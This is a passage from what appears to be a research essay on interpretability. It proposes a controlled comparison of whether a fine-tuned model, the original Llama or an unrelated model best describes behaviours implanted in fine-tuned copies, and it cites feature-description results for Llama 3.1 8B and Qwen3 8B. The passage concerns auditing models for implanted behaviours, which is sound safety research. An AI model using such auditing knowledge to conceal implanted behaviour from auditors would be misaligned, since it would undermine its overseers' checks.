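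A fair comparison would give three readers the same fine-tuned copies and the same correct descriptions. The readers would be the copy itself with the shared adapter, the original Llama receiving the copy's activations, and an unrelated model receiving them through a converter. All three would also be given copies with no implanted behaviour, so that a reader couldn't score well by always reporting one. The amount of training should vary too, because some readers may need more examples than others. Li and colleagues compared models describing the features inside Llama 3.1 8B. With 0.8% of the examples, Llama reached 71 to 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen3 8B reached only 24 to 66% of its own. If outside readers of the fine-tuned copies caught up after more examples, the model's advantage would be that it learns to read its own activations faster. That would save an auditor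 time, but it wouldn't give the model information that nobody else could get.
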